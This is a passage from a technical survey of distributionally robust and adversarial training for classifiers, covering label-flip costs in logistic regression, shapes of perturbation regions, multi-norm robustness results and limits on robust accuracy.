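where G is the expected loss given x, as before. This equals the average of G over the worst α₀ share of inputs, and η acts as the threshold where that share begins.

Averaging over labels before choosing the worst inputs keeps the adversary from selecting examples just because their labels are noisy. Duchi and colleagues illustrate this with a regression problem in which 15% of the inputs are negative and have exact outcomes y = |x|, while the rest are positive and have noisy outcomes around the same curve. The model is a straight line through the origin. Ordinary training gives a slope of 1, which fits the majority but has an average absolute error of 1 on the minority, against about 0.8 on the majority. An adversary that reweights individual examples mostly selects the noisiest points of the majority. An adversary that holds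 P(y | x) fixed selects inputs with a high expected loss, and training against it gives a slope near 0, where the two groups have similar errors.

In practice most inputs come with a single label, so G is hard to estimate. Duchi and colleagues assume that G varies smoothly with x and pool the losses of nearby examples. In a simulation with a 15% minority, their method's loss stayed within 1.2 times that of the best possible model for every size of worst-off group they tested. Ordinary training and reweighting individual examples did much worse on the smallest groups. But the benefit depends on label noise. If x determines the label exactly, G is the loss itself, and an exact version of this adversary that counts errors has the same problem that Hu and colleagues found.

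Fixing P(y | x) can also be too optimistic. Duchi and colleagues consider this assumption natural when people assign labels by looking at x, but not when unrecorded causes differ between groups. For example, if a model uses the type of crime to predict whether someone will reoffend, income or location may also affect the outcome and vary with race. They therefore offer a version that lets unrecorded causes change the expected loss at each x by up to a chosen amount.

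Kepplinger and Vidyashankar consider the case where labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled inputs from the new one are available. Their covariate-level adversary chooses a distribution of x within set divergences of both the old and new inputs, and the labels follow the old P(y | x). If the true label probabilities differ in the new setting, the bound on the loss there needs an added correction. For a loss between 0 and M and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the correction is M√(δ/2), where δ is the average divergence between the new and old label probabilities at the same x. With M = 1 and δ = 0.02, the correction is 0.1. Under true covariate shift δ is zero, but checking this requires labels from the new setting.

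The reweighting adversary holds P(y | x) fixed and has α₀ = ¼, so it can put all the weight on one of the four points, but it cannot move a point to −0.5. Two classifiers that answer − below a threshold and + above it show that the feature-only adversary has the opposite limits.

| Threshold | Ordinary error | Feature-only adversary, ε = 0.1 | Reweighting adversary, α₀ = ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.95 | 0% | 25% | 0% |
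| −1.5 | 25% | 25% | 100% |

With the threshold at −0.95, the classifier is right on all four points, so no reweighting can cause errors, but moving −1 to −0.9 does. With the threshold at −1.5, the classifier is already wrong at −1, and small moves add no further errors, but the reweighting adversary can make that point the whole population. A model trained only against small alterations may therefore still fail a minority group that becomes more common, while training only for worst-off groups may leave a model that misclassifies an image when a few pixels are altered. Duchi and colleagues make the same distinction when they exclude DRO with Wasserstein balls from their comparisons because it protects against other shifts, including adversarial attacks, and guarantees nothing for subpopulations.

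## What changes if labels can be changed at a finite cost?

If changing a label has a finite cost, the adversary can spend part of its budget on turning correct labels into wrong ones, and training against it gives a model that makes fewer very confident predictions. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, worked this out for one of the most common linear classifiers. Their transport cost is

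c(z, z′) = ‖x − x′‖ + κ·1{y ≠ y′},

where ‖x − x′‖ is the distance the features move and κ is the label price. With κ = 2, flipping a label costs as much as moving the features by 2, and doing both costs the sum. Setting κ = ∞ brings back the covariate-shift cost, here with plain distance as the feature cost. Published values of κ aren't always comparable. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) charges κ|y − y′| with labels −1 and +1, so a flip there costs 2κ.

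### The worst loss for a linear model

Logistic regression gives each input a score θᵀx, the sum of its features weighted by θ. With labels −1 and +1, the margin m = y·θᵀx is positive when the model is right, and large when it is also confident. The logistic loss is

ℓ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)).

Flipping the label turns m into −m. Since log(1 + e^m) = m + log(1 + e^(−m)), a flip raises the loss by m. If the model gets the example wrong, m is negative and a flip would lower the loss, so the adversary leaves that label alone.

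The robust surrogate loss of Sinha and colleagues penalizes the adversary by γ per unit of transport cost. A label flip then incurs a penalty of γκ, so it benefits the adversary only if m exceeds γκ.

The dual norm ‖θ‖* is the most that the score can change when the features x move a distance of 1. It is the ordinary length of θ for ℓ2 distance and the sum of the absolute weights for ℓ∞ distance. The logistic loss is never steeper than 1, so moving x by d raises the loss by at most ‖θ‖*d, while the adversary incurs a penalty of γd. If γ is at least ‖θ‖*, the adversary gains nothing by moving x. If γ is smaller, the adversary can gain without limit by moving x ever farther, because the steepness of the loss approaches that limit of 1 as the margin becomes very negative. The surrogate is then infinite, which rules out such values of γ.

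For γ ≥ ‖θ‖*, the adversary's only decision at each point is whether to flip, and the surrogate loss is

max{ ℓ(m), ℓ(−m) − γκ } = ℓ(m) + max(0, m − γκ).

By strong duality, the worst expected loss over all distributions within transport cost ρ of the N training examples is

min over γ ≥ ‖θ‖* of { γρ + (1/N) Σ [ ℓ(m_i) + max(0, m_i − γκ) ] }.

Training also minimises this over θ. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues show that the whole problem is convex, so standard solvers can find the best model.

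As κ grows, γκ eventually exceeds every margin and the extra terms vanish. The smallest allowed γ is then the best one, which leaves

(1/N) Σ ℓ(m_i) + ρ‖θ‖*.

This is ordinary norm regularisation, the penalty on large weights that statisticians had long used to stop a model from fitting the quirks of a small dataset. Here the same penalty comes from an adversary who cannot change the labels. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* extends the result to support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with a different loss.

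The equivalence holds only if features can take any value. The adversary approaches the full penalty ρ‖θ‖* only by moving a tiny share of the mass extremely far, which is impossible when the features are pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1. For bounded features, *Regularization via Mass Transportation* derives a larger convex problem when the loss is piecewise linear.

### Three margins and two label prices

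The table below uses three training examples with margins −1, 0.5 and 4, with ‖θ‖* = 1 and ρ = 0.5. The best γ is then 1 for both label costs κ. The last two columns give the extra term max(0, m − γκ).

| Margin | Loss | Loss after a flip | Extra term, κ = 1 | Extra term, κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.31 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 4.02 | 3 | 0 |

The average loss is 0.60. With κ = 5, flipping labels gives the adversary no advantage, and the worst expected loss is 0.60 + 0.5 = 1.10, the same as with κ = ∞. With κ = 1, the extra terms average 1 and raise the worst expected loss to 2.10. The adversary flips the label of the confident example, which holds a third of the mass. This has a transport cost of 1/3 and raises the expected loss by 4/3. The adversary uses its remaining budget of 1/6 to move features, which adds an amount approaching 1/6.

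With κ = 1 and a smaller budget of ρ = 0.1, the best γ rises to 4. The adversary now flips the label on a tenth of the total mass, all from the confident example, and moves no features. This adds 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 to the average loss, compared with only 0.1 when κ = 5.

In general, the adversary gains m/κ per unit of cost by flipping a label and at most ‖θ‖* by moving an input. It therefore flips labels only where m/κ exceeds ‖θ‖*, starting with the largest-margin example.

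### What the label price means

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues interpret κ as the modeller's trust in the training labels. At κ = 0, the modeller does not trust them. The adversary can then give every example the label with the higher loss at no transport cost, so the best model has θ = 0 and assigns each class a probability of ½ for every input.

Between the extremes, the extra term penalises the most confident correct predictions. This keeps the model from relying too much on any one label, but it doesn't find or correct labels that are already wrong. A mislabelled example with a margin of −4 still incurs its full loss of about 4.02 and keeps pulling the model towards the wrong answer. The adversary is also more selective than most real sources of error. It attacks the clearest inputs, whereas human labellers probably make more mistakes on ambiguous ones.

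A finite κ does make a guarantee possible. Suppose 5% of the training labels are wrong. Correcting them would have a transport cost of 0.05κ, so the ball of radius ρ around the training data contains the corrected dataset if ρ is at least 0.05κ. The worst expected loss over the ball is then an upper bound on the loss over the corrected data. With ρ = 0.01, for instance, κ can be at most 0.2. If the corrections change the class proportions, no finite ρ is large enough when κ = ∞.

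Sampling alone causes the same difficulty. If two classes are equally common but a sample of 100 has 47 examples of one and 53 of the other, the true distribution is at an infinite distance from the sample when κ = ∞. A finite price allows the adversary to correct the proportions for 0.03κ, plus whatever it costs to move the features. (As *Regularization via Mass Transportation* notes, the worst loss over a ball can still bound the true loss when the true distribution lies outside.)

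Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues argue that setting κ = ∞ reflects a belief that labels are exact, which is "not tenable in most applications". They also write, incorrectly, that it prevents the two classes from sharing any input. An adversary can move a + example and a − example to the same point at a finite cost without changing their labels. *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, a later paper by the same three researchers, drops the claim about shared inputs but keeps the one about exact labels.

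### Experiments with different label prices

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared κ = 1 with κ = ∞ on three small datasets and three pairs of MNIST digits. They averaged results over 100 random trials, training on 60% of each small dataset or on 1,000 digits. They measured accuracy and the average loss over the worst share of test cases, here called the tail loss.

| Dataset | Accuracy, κ = ∞ | Accuracy, κ = 1 | Tail loss, κ = ∞ | Tail loss, κ = 1 |
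|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 86.1% | 87.0% | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Thoracic surgery | 83.1% | 83.8% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Breast cancer | 95.5% | 95.8% | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 98.0% | 98.6% | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Digits 5 and 6 | 95.7% | 96.7% | 1.35 | 0.84 |

Accuracy improves by at most one percentage point, and on the three small datasets the gains are smaller than the spread between trials. The tail loss falls more clearly, which fits the theory, since the largest logistic losses come from confident mistakes.

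*Regularization via Mass Transportation* tested five values of κ, the cost of changing a label, on support vector machines trained to distinguish similar digits, with 500 training images and 100 trials. Accuracy was best with κ = 0.25 at every ρ, and clearly worse with lower or higher values. Setting κ = 0.25 also gave good results over a wider range of ρ than κ = ∞ did, which makes ρ easier to choose.

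The benefit of a finite κ depended on the type of model. With κ chosen by cross-validation (testing each setting on held-out parts of the training data), accuracy on the digits 3 and 8 rose from 95.2% to 97.0% for one family of nonlinear classifiers, but only from 97.0% to 97.2% for another. On ten other datasets, a finite κ usually helped a little, though on the ionosphere data it was slightly worse for two of the three feature distances. In a test of recognizing objects in photographs, the mean score over 20 categories rose from 69.92 to 70.69, and four categories accounted for nearly all the gain.

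These comparisons are somewhat biased towards a finite κ, because tuning κ can still select κ = ∞ when no finite value works better. The experiments show that a finite κ can be a better regulariser when data are scarce. They used no deliberately corrupted training labels, so they don't measure how well a finite κ works when a known share of the labels is wrong.

### Adding an attacker at test time

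A finite κ can also be combined with ordinary adversarial training. In *Distributionally and Adversarially Robust Logistic Regression via Intersecting Wasserstein Balls*, Selvi, Kreačić and colleagues (2024) observe that adversarially trained models often overfit badly. They therefore guard against both an attacker who alters each input at test time and the error from having only a small sample.

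For a linear model, the worst feature-only attack with a budget of ε lowers the margin by ε‖θ‖*, where ‖·‖* is the dual of the norm that measures the attack's size. The loss becomes log(1 + exp(−m + ε‖θ‖*)). Selvi and colleagues minimise the worst expected value of this loss over a Wasserstein ball around the training data, with a finite cost κ for changing a label. The attacker still cannot change labels, but the ball includes distributions whose labels differ from those in the training data. The problem remains convex.

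A ball large enough to contain the true distribution also contains many implausible ones. To exclude some of them, Selvi and colleagues draw a second ball around auxiliary data, such as synthetic examples or data from a related source, and require the worst-case distribution to lie in both balls. Finding the exact worst case is NP-hard even with one training example and one auxiliary example, so they solve a convex approximation. If the auxiliary data are useless, cross-validation can make the second ball so large that it has no effect.

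In one experiment, classifiers were trained to separate the digits 1 and 7 with 1,000 training images and 1,000 auxiliary images by other writers. The table gives error rates, averaged over 25 runs, without an attack and under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 128/255.

| Training method | No attack | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 1.55% | 99.93% |
| Adversarial training | 1.55% | 3.36% |
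| Adversarial training on both datasets | 1.19% | 2.54% |
| Adversarial training with one ball | 0.64% | 2.40% |
| Adversarial training with two balls | 0.53% | 2.12% |

Two balls also gave the lowest error on all ten smaller datasets under a weak ℓ2 attack. On one of these, a hearing-disorder dataset with 33 training examples, the error fell from 21.5% with adversarial training to 11.8% with one ball and 9.0% with two.

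It is unclear how much of this comes from the finite label cost κ. Selvi and colleagues chose not to test κ = ∞ because they think ignoring label uncertainty is a main cause of overfitting in adversarial training. They did test adversarial training with a budget larger than the attacker's, which adds protection for the features alone. Its error under the ℓ2 attack was 2.72%, compared with 2.40% for one ball, but the methods also differ in that adversarial training limits the change to each point, while one ball limits the average change.

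The experiments assume that the defender knows the type and strength of the attack. The second ball also becomes less useful as training data accumulate, because its radius has to cover the distance between the true and auxiliary distributions, and more examples don't shrink that distance.

### Using unlabelled data to restrain the adversary

Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019), in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning*, address the problem of oversized balls when labels are scarce but inputs are plentiful. They trained the robust logistic regression described above on 20 labelled examples from a breast cancer dataset, with increasing values of ρ. Long before the ball was large enough to include the test distribution, the model gave both classes a probability of ½ for every input. The model predicted best when ρ was about 1% of the distance to the test distribution.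 Choosing ρ by cross-validation may therefore regularise the model well but lose the guarantee that motivated the ball.

Their remedy requires the distribution of x to match the unlabelled data and the share of each class to lie within a chosen interval. The adversary can no longer invent inputs, but it can still choose how to assign labels to the real ones. In the earlier four-point example, it could still swap the labels at −1 and 1, since the swap changes neither the distribution of x nor the class proportions.

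To compute the worst case, the algorithm takes one unlabelled input at a time. It considers every class the input might have and every labelled example its mass might come from, and picks the combination with the highest loss after subtracting penalties for transport and for the other restrictions. It then adjusts the model and the penalties, and repeats with new inputs.

Across 14 datasets, Frogner and colleagues often obtained useful classifiers with meaningful bounds on their loss where the unrestricted ball gave neither. The predicted probabilities also stayed almost equally accurate as ρ grew, until the model's confidence collapsed. The bound holds only if the true distribution satisfies all the restrictions, so the unlabelled inputs must resemble those the classifier will receive in use, a condition that an attacker breaks by altering inputs at test time.

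### When to fix the labels and when to price them

A finite κ makes sense when the training labels are in doubt. Medical records may contain wrong diagnoses, hurried annotators make mistakes, and a small sample may misrepresent how common each class is. It also suits problems in which the same features can lead to different outcomes. κ needs to match the scale of the features, because dividing every feature by ten makes a label flip cost ten times as much relative to the same move. In their tests on smaller datasets, Selvi and colleagues put numerical features on a common scale and then try κ = 1, √n and n, where n is the number of features. With their ℓ1 distance, a flip at κ = n costs as much as moving every feature by one unit.

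An infinite label cost is the better assumption when the labels are reliable and the attacker can alter only the input. With a low finite cost, the adversary can use its budget to flip labels instead of altering features. In the example with ρ = 0.1 and κ = 1, it used its whole budget on labels, so training against it would not have directly pushed the model to resist altered features. When both the labels and the future inputs are in doubt, the approach of Selvi and colleagues avoids this trade-off by giving the attacker a separate budget that it can use only on features.

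## What shapes can the perturbation region take?

After setting an infinite cost on label changes, the modeller still has to choose the feature cost c_x. They assign low costs to input changes the classifier should ignore, and high or infinite costs to changes that might alter the correct label or that no attacker could make.

The 0–∞ cost can describe a region U(x) of any shape, since we can set c_x to 0 for every x′ in U(x) and ∞ elsewhere. With a graded cost, the region for each input is the set of x′ whose cost is within the budget.

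### Three kinds of ball

The most common regions are balls, which contain every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε, where p is 1, 2 or ∞. The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. In two dimensions the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ∞ ball is a square, and the ℓ1 ball is a square rotated 45 degrees.

In high dimensions the balls differ much more. A CIFAR10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) uses budgets of 12 for ℓ1, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 8/255 (about 0.031) for ℓ∞. Here are four possible changes to such an image.

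| Change | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size | Balls that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 numbers by 0.03 | 92 | 1.66 | 0.03 | ℓ∞ only |
| 10 numbers by 1 | 10 | 3.16 | 1 | ℓ1 only |
| One number by 0.3 and 3,000 by 0.007 | 21.3 | 0.49 | 0.3 | ℓ2 only |
| 400 numbers by 0.025 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.025 | all three |

An ℓ∞ ball allows any pattern of changes as long as each one is faint. An ℓ1 ball allows a few drastic changes, such as specks or a thin scratch, and an ℓ2 ball allows moderate changes of both kinds. Using any of these balls assumes that the changes it allows do not change the label. All three treat the object and its background alike. Shifting the whole picture by one pixel is not a small change in any of the three norms, although it rarely changes what the picture shows.

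Scores for different balls are not directly comparable. *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026) reports ordinary adversarial training of the same type of network on CIFAR10 with two regions. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, clean accuracy was 82.4% and accuracy under a matching attack was 52.8%. With an ℓ2 budget of 128/255, the figures were 88.8% and 68.8%. The second network's higher scores don't show that it is more robust, because it faced a different attacker.

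### Several norms at once

A real attacker need not keep to one norm. To cover all three balls, one takes the lowest of their costs,

c_x = min(c_1, c_2, c_∞),

which is 0 whenever x′ lies in at least one ball. Union accuracy is the share of images that a classifier gets right wherever the adversary moves within the combined region. It cannot exceed the lowest of the three separate accuracies.

The most direct defence is to attack each image within all three balls and train on the altered copy with the highest loss. A second method trains on the average of the three losses. The average does not correspond to any single region, because good results in two balls can make up for a failure in the third. Methods that need less computation pick one attack at random for each training step. One of them, E-AT, picks only between ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

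RAMP, the method of Jiang and Singh, starts from worst-case training on two of the norms. It adds a loss that penalizes differences between the network's predictions for two altered copies of an image, using only images that the network still classifies correctly under one of the attacks. It also mixes in some of the weight changes that ordinary training would make. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 for a small network, with the same three budgets as above.

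| Training | Clean | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 84.2% | 47.4% | – | – | – |
| Average of three | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| E-AT | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| Worst of three | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

Compared with ℓ∞ training alone, training on the worst of the three perturbations lowers clean accuracy by 3.8 percentage points and ℓ∞ accuracy by 1.7. Averaging over the three keeps clean accuracy high but lowers ℓ∞ accuracy by 6.6 points, which also reduces accuracy on the union.

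E-AT does reasonably well against ℓ2 attacks without training on them, and some arithmetic suggests why. Suppose a change has an ℓ2 size of 0.5, spread equally over k input values. It fits in the ℓ1 ball if k is at most 576 and in the ℓ∞ ball if k is at least 255, so every such change is in at least one ball that E-AT covers. If the ℓ2 size is 1.5, the change fits in the ℓ1 ball only if k is at most 64, and in the ℓ∞ ball only if k is at least 2,287. Changes with k between 64 and 2,287 are in neither ball, so the network hasn't trained on them.

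Jiang and Singh also tested that larger ℓ2 budget. E-AT had 25.5% accuracy under ℓ2 attack and 83.5% clean accuracy, while training on the worst of three had 35.7% and 74.6%. Covering the gap between the balls thus gained about ten points of robustness and lost about nine points of clean accuracy.

Recent gains from better training methods have been small. Jin and colleagues extended RAMP with a penalty on correlations between a network's weights. With the larger ℓ2 budget, this raised union accuracy from 37.1% to 37.5% and clean accuracy from 74.4% to 74.9%. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and a smaller ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, it raised union accuracy from 59.1% to 59.9%. Larger networks and extra data seem to help more. Jiang and Singh applied RAMP to a much larger network already trained on extra data against ℓ∞ perturbations, and it reached 53.3% union accuracy and 90.6% clean accuracy at the original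 budgets. Their best union accuracy on ImageNet, which contains photographs in 1,000 classes, was 29.1%, with different budgets.

Published "union" figures are not always comparable. *Generalist++* (2025) defines union robustness as the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy, which would give the network trained on the worst of three a score of 55.9% instead of 44.0%.

### Features that cannot move, or move at a higher price

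Sometimes an attacker can reach only part of the input. Sinha and colleagues point out that an infinite cost can protect any chosen coordinates, for example every pixel outside a small fixed patch of an image. If A is the set of coordinates that may change and B the set that may not, one such cost is

c_x(x, x′) = ‖x′_A − x_A‖² + ∞·1{x′_B ≠ x_B}.

The region is a slice through a ball, with every coordinate in B held at its original value. Defining it this way assumes that the modeller knows which coordinates the attacker can change. If a sticker could be placed anywhere on a sign, the region is a union of such slices, one for each position.

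In tabular data, some fields are fixed and others differ in how easily they change. A weighted distance expresses this:

c_x(x, x′) = Σ w_i² (x′_i − x_i)².

The region is an ellipsoid, which is narrow in the directions with large weights. An infinite weight fixes a feature completely.

Suppose a loan applicant is 40 years old, with an income of $50,000 and 3 bank accounts. The label is whether the applicant will repay. Age cannot change, income has a weight of 2 when measured in units of $5,000, and the number of accounts has a weight of 1. If income changes by m units and the number of accounts by a, the cost is (2m)² + a² when age stays the same and ∞ otherwise. The table shows which changes a budget of 4 per applicant allows.

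| Altered applicant | Cost | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Age 40, $50,000, 5 accounts | 0 + 4 = 4 | yes |
| Age 40, $55,000, 3 accounts | 4 + 0 = 4 | yes |
| Age 40, $52,500, 4 accounts | 1 + 1 = 2 | yes |
| Age 40, $55,000, 4 accounts | 4 + 1 = 5 | no |
| Age 40, $50,000, 6 accounts | 0 + 9 = 9 | no |
| Age 41, $50,000, 3 accounts | ∞ | no |

By choosing these weights and this budget, the lender assumes that opening two accounts or earning $5,000 more would not change whether this person repays.

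The weights also affect which features a model comes to rely on. If a linear model gives feature i a coefficient θ_i and features can take any value, an adversary with a budget of B per input can change the score by at most

√B · √( Σ (θ_i / w_i)² ).

Doubling w_i halves feature i's contribution to the adversary's power, and a fixed feature contributes nothing. Training against this adversary therefore discourages reliance on the number of accounts more strongly than reliance on income, and does not discourage reliance on age.

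### Learning the weights from data

In *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Liu, Shen and colleagues learn the weights instead of setting them by hand. Their example is a classifier that separates waterbirds from landbirds. The bird is a stable feature, because its relation to the label is the same everywhere, while the background is unstable. If the adversary altered the bird, the label ought to change too, so stable features should have a high transport cost. A low cost for the background lets the adversary change it, which teaches the classifier to ignore it.

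The method needs training data from several environments, and it assumes that the stable features carry all the information about the label that holds in every environment. It alternates between training the model against an adversary with the current weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the model's average loss across environments plus a multiple of the largest difference in loss between any two environments. Every weight is at least 1, and the smallest is exactly 1. No move therefore has a lower transport cost than it would without weights, so the adversary can never do more with the same budget than it could without them.

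In one simulation, Liu and colleagues trained linear regressions on 2,000 points, 95% of them from an environment where an unstable feature closely tracked the outcome. Across ten test environments, the mean error was 0.572 with ordinary training, 0.532 with an unweighted Wasserstein adversary, and 0.452 with learned weights. The standard deviation between environments fell from 0.140 with ordinary training to 0.017 with learned weights.

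The results on images were weaker. In a two-class digit task where the link between colour and label reversed at test time, ordinary training scored 8.5%, the unweighted adversary 48% and the weighted one 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Random label noise in this task limits a classifier that uses only the digit's shape to about 80%, so the weighted method recovered little of the useful information. On house prices, the weighted method did better than the other methods on houses built long after those in the training data, but slightly worse than some of them on houses from the same decades as the training data.

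### Free changes to sensitive attributes

The lender in the example might not want a model that relies on age. A fairness cost makes the opposite choice and sets the transport cost of changing age at or near zero. The applicant still can't become younger, but the adversary now tests whether the model would perform worse if the applicant's age were different.

Yurochkin, Bower and Sun (2019), in *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness*, compare this to studies in which researchers send employers identical résumés with different names. Their feature cost is

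c_x(x, x′) = (x − x′)ᵀ Σ (x − x′),

where the matrix Σ removes the sensitive directions before measuring the distance. The region is a tube that extends without limit along those directions and is narrow in all others. In a linear model, any reliance on a free direction gives the adversary unlimited power, so training removes it. The cost assumes that the correct output does not depend on the sensitive attribute, and as before it puts an infinite price on changing the label.

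In one experiment, Yurochkin and colleagues trained a small network to classify words as positive or negative. The ordinary network scored names typical of white Americans higher than names typical of African Americans, though people's names should have no sentiment. They defined the sensitive directions once from a general list of popular baby names and once from the 94 names used in the test. To check beyond names, they also compared sentences proposing Italian food with sentences proposing Mexican food. The gaps below are differences in the network's raw sentiment scores.

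| Training | Accuracy | Race gap | Gender gap | Cuisine gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 7.01 | 5.59 | 4.10 |
| Adversary with Euclidean distance | 94% | 3.88 | 1.42 | 1.33 |
| Fairness cost, baby names | 94% | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness cost, test names | 93% | 0.11 | 0.04 | 1.11 |

A general-purpose adversary reduced the gaps, but one with the right transport cost nearly removed them. Using the test names themselves to define the directions worked best on those names but less well on the sentences about food, so a very specific list of directions can overfit.

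Fairness reduced accuracy more in a second experiment, which predicted whether people earned at least $50,000. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the two classes, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%. The share of people whose prediction stayed the same whatever their recorded gender and race rose from 86.5% to 98.4%. The share whose prediction stayed the same when the only change was between "husband" and "wife" rose from 84.8% to 93.4%, although the sensitive directions did not directly include that field.

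### Changes shared by many inputs

All the costs above price each input separately. Some disturbances affect many inputs in the same way, as when a laboratory processes a batch of samples with slightly different equipment. Farnia, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Group-Structured Adversarial Training*, therefore set a price for altering a whole group of m inputs. If δ_i is the change to input i, they combine the sum of ‖δ_i‖² with one of three further terms, whose relative weight α they choose:

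- For one change common to every input, the extra term is infinite unless all the δ_i are equal.
- For changes to the same few features, it adds up, over features, the ℓ2 size of that feature's changes across the group.
- For a few shared patterns, it adds up the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the δ_i. This sum tends to be small when every row is a mixture of a few patterns.

The region is now a set of altered groups, so how the adversary may alter one input depends on how it alters the others. As with single inputs, changing any label in the group has an infinite transport cost.

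In tests by Farnia and colleagues, matching the defence to a common change helped only a little. Under such an attack, the matched defence reached 97.6% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 96.8% for standard adversarial training, and 75.2% on CIFAR10, compared with 74.5%. The second cost also helped with choosing features. A network trained on the 100 genetic markers that the adversary attacked most identified people's continent of origin with 94.5% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for 107 markers chosen by the lasso, a standard linear method.

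### Distances that a network learns

Pixel distances are a poor guide to meaning, since a digit in colour is far from the same digit in grey. Volpi, Namkoong and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains via Adversarial Data Augmentation*, measure distance inside the classifier instead:

c_x(x, x′) = ½‖g(x) − g(x′)‖²,

where g(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, from which the final layer computes the class. The region has no simple shape in pixels, and it changes during training because g does. The cost assumes that inputs with similar g(x) have the same meaning, which may fail if the network has learned the wrong features. A change that g does not register is free, but it doesn't raise the loss either, because the loss depends on x only through g(x).

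Volpi and colleagues wanted to train a classifier on one kind of data, or domain, so that it would work on others. Their method trains a network, creates altered copies of the images that raise its loss minus the penalty, adds them to the dataset with their original labels, and repeats. They trained on 10,000 MNIST digits and tested on four other digit collections. Measuring distance in feature space gave better results on unseen domains than measuring it in pixels. The method classified house numbers from street photographs, digits on coloured backgrounds and synthetic digits more accurately than ordinary training did. It was less accurate on a set of postal digits that closely resemble MNIST, probably because the worst-case copies prepare the network for more distant data.

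This cost can also be too strict. *Learning to Learn Single Domain Generalization* (2020) argues that the cost keeps altered images too close to the originals to imitate a very different domain, and adds a term that relaxes it.

A perceptual distance uses the same kind of formula but takes g from a separate network that stays fixed during training, so the region doesn't shift as the classifier learns. This assumes that pictures with similar internal responses in that network also look similar to people.

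Learned perturbation sets dispense with a distance between images. One trains a generator G on pairs of originals and real alterations, such as the same scene in different light, and defines

U(x) = { G(x, u) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε },

where u is a short list of numbers that controls the alteration. The feature cost is 0 inside this set and ∞ outside it. This suits changes that are easy to photograph and hard to write as a formula, but it relies on the pairs being typical and on G leaving the content alone.

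### Wasserstein distances between images

The Wasserstein distance can also serve as c_x, which invites confusion. In this role it treats the brightness in a single image as mass and measures how far that mass must move to turn the image into another. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a column of 20 white pixels on black, and the column moves one pixel to the right. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is √40, or about 6.3. If the total brightness is normalized to one, the Wasserstein distance W_1 is one pixel width. A ball in this distance contains images made by shifting brightness short distances, so using this ball as the perturbation region assumes that such shifts don't change the label.

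In DRO, by contrast, the mass being transported is probability over labelled examples. Farnia and colleagues cite the two lines of work separately. One can combine them by using the distance between images as the feature cost within the distance between datasets.

### When the attack lies outside the region

Jiang and Singh measured how well robustness carries over to attacks not used in training. They trained larger networks on CIFAR10 and tested them on six attacks collected by Laidlaw and colleagues. The table shows three of these attacks and the union of all six. The ℓ0 attack changes a few pixels by any amount, and the JPEG attack alters the numbers that store a compressed image.

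| Training | ℓ0 | Snow | JPEG | Union of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 79.0% | 22.9% | 48.4% | 12.8% |
| ℓ2 | 67.5% | 26.1% | 45.4% | 16.2% |
| ℓ∞ | 55.5% | 32.9% | 33.4% | 19.1% |
| E-AT | 58.5% | 35.3% | 60.3% | 21.9% |
| Worst of three | 56.2% | 35.4% | 55.7% | 24.4% |
| RAMP | 55.5% | 40.2% | 56.1% | 26.1% |

Training with ℓ1 helps most against the ℓ0 attack, which also changes few pixels, but gives the lowest union accuracy, the share of images classified correctly when the adversary may choose among all six attacks. Training on several norms raises union accuracy, yet even the best network fails on almost three quarters of the images. Resistance to ordinary image faults such as blur and noise does not ensure resistance to these attacks. A network designed for those faults scored 91.1% on them but had a union accuracy of 0%.

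Training against more attacks can reduce robustness to some of them. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures how training against each of 21 attacks affects robustness to the others, starting from an ℓ∞-trained network. Training against ℓp attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which change properties such as colour instead of adding faint noise, but training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce ℓp robustness. The effects added up to −0.355, so the losses outweighed the gains. A modeller who expects several kinds of attack therefore can't assume that training against one will help with the rest, or that adding the others will preserve robustness to the first.

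## What is the best accuracy any classifier can reach for a given region?

Robust accuracy may be low because training missed a better classifier, or because the perturbation region is so large that no better classifier exists. We can tell these apart by computing the lowest robust error, which is the smallest error rate any classifier could have against the adversary. The best possible robust accuracy is 1 minus this number, and it depends only on the data and the region. If the adversary can move two examples of different classes to the same input, no classifier can get both right, and this limits the accuracy any classifier can reach.

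Two such examples are said to collide. Examples x and x′ collide when the regions U(x) and U(x′) share an input. If the regions are balls of radius ε, they collide when the distance between x and x′ is at most 2ε, since both can then move to the midpoint.

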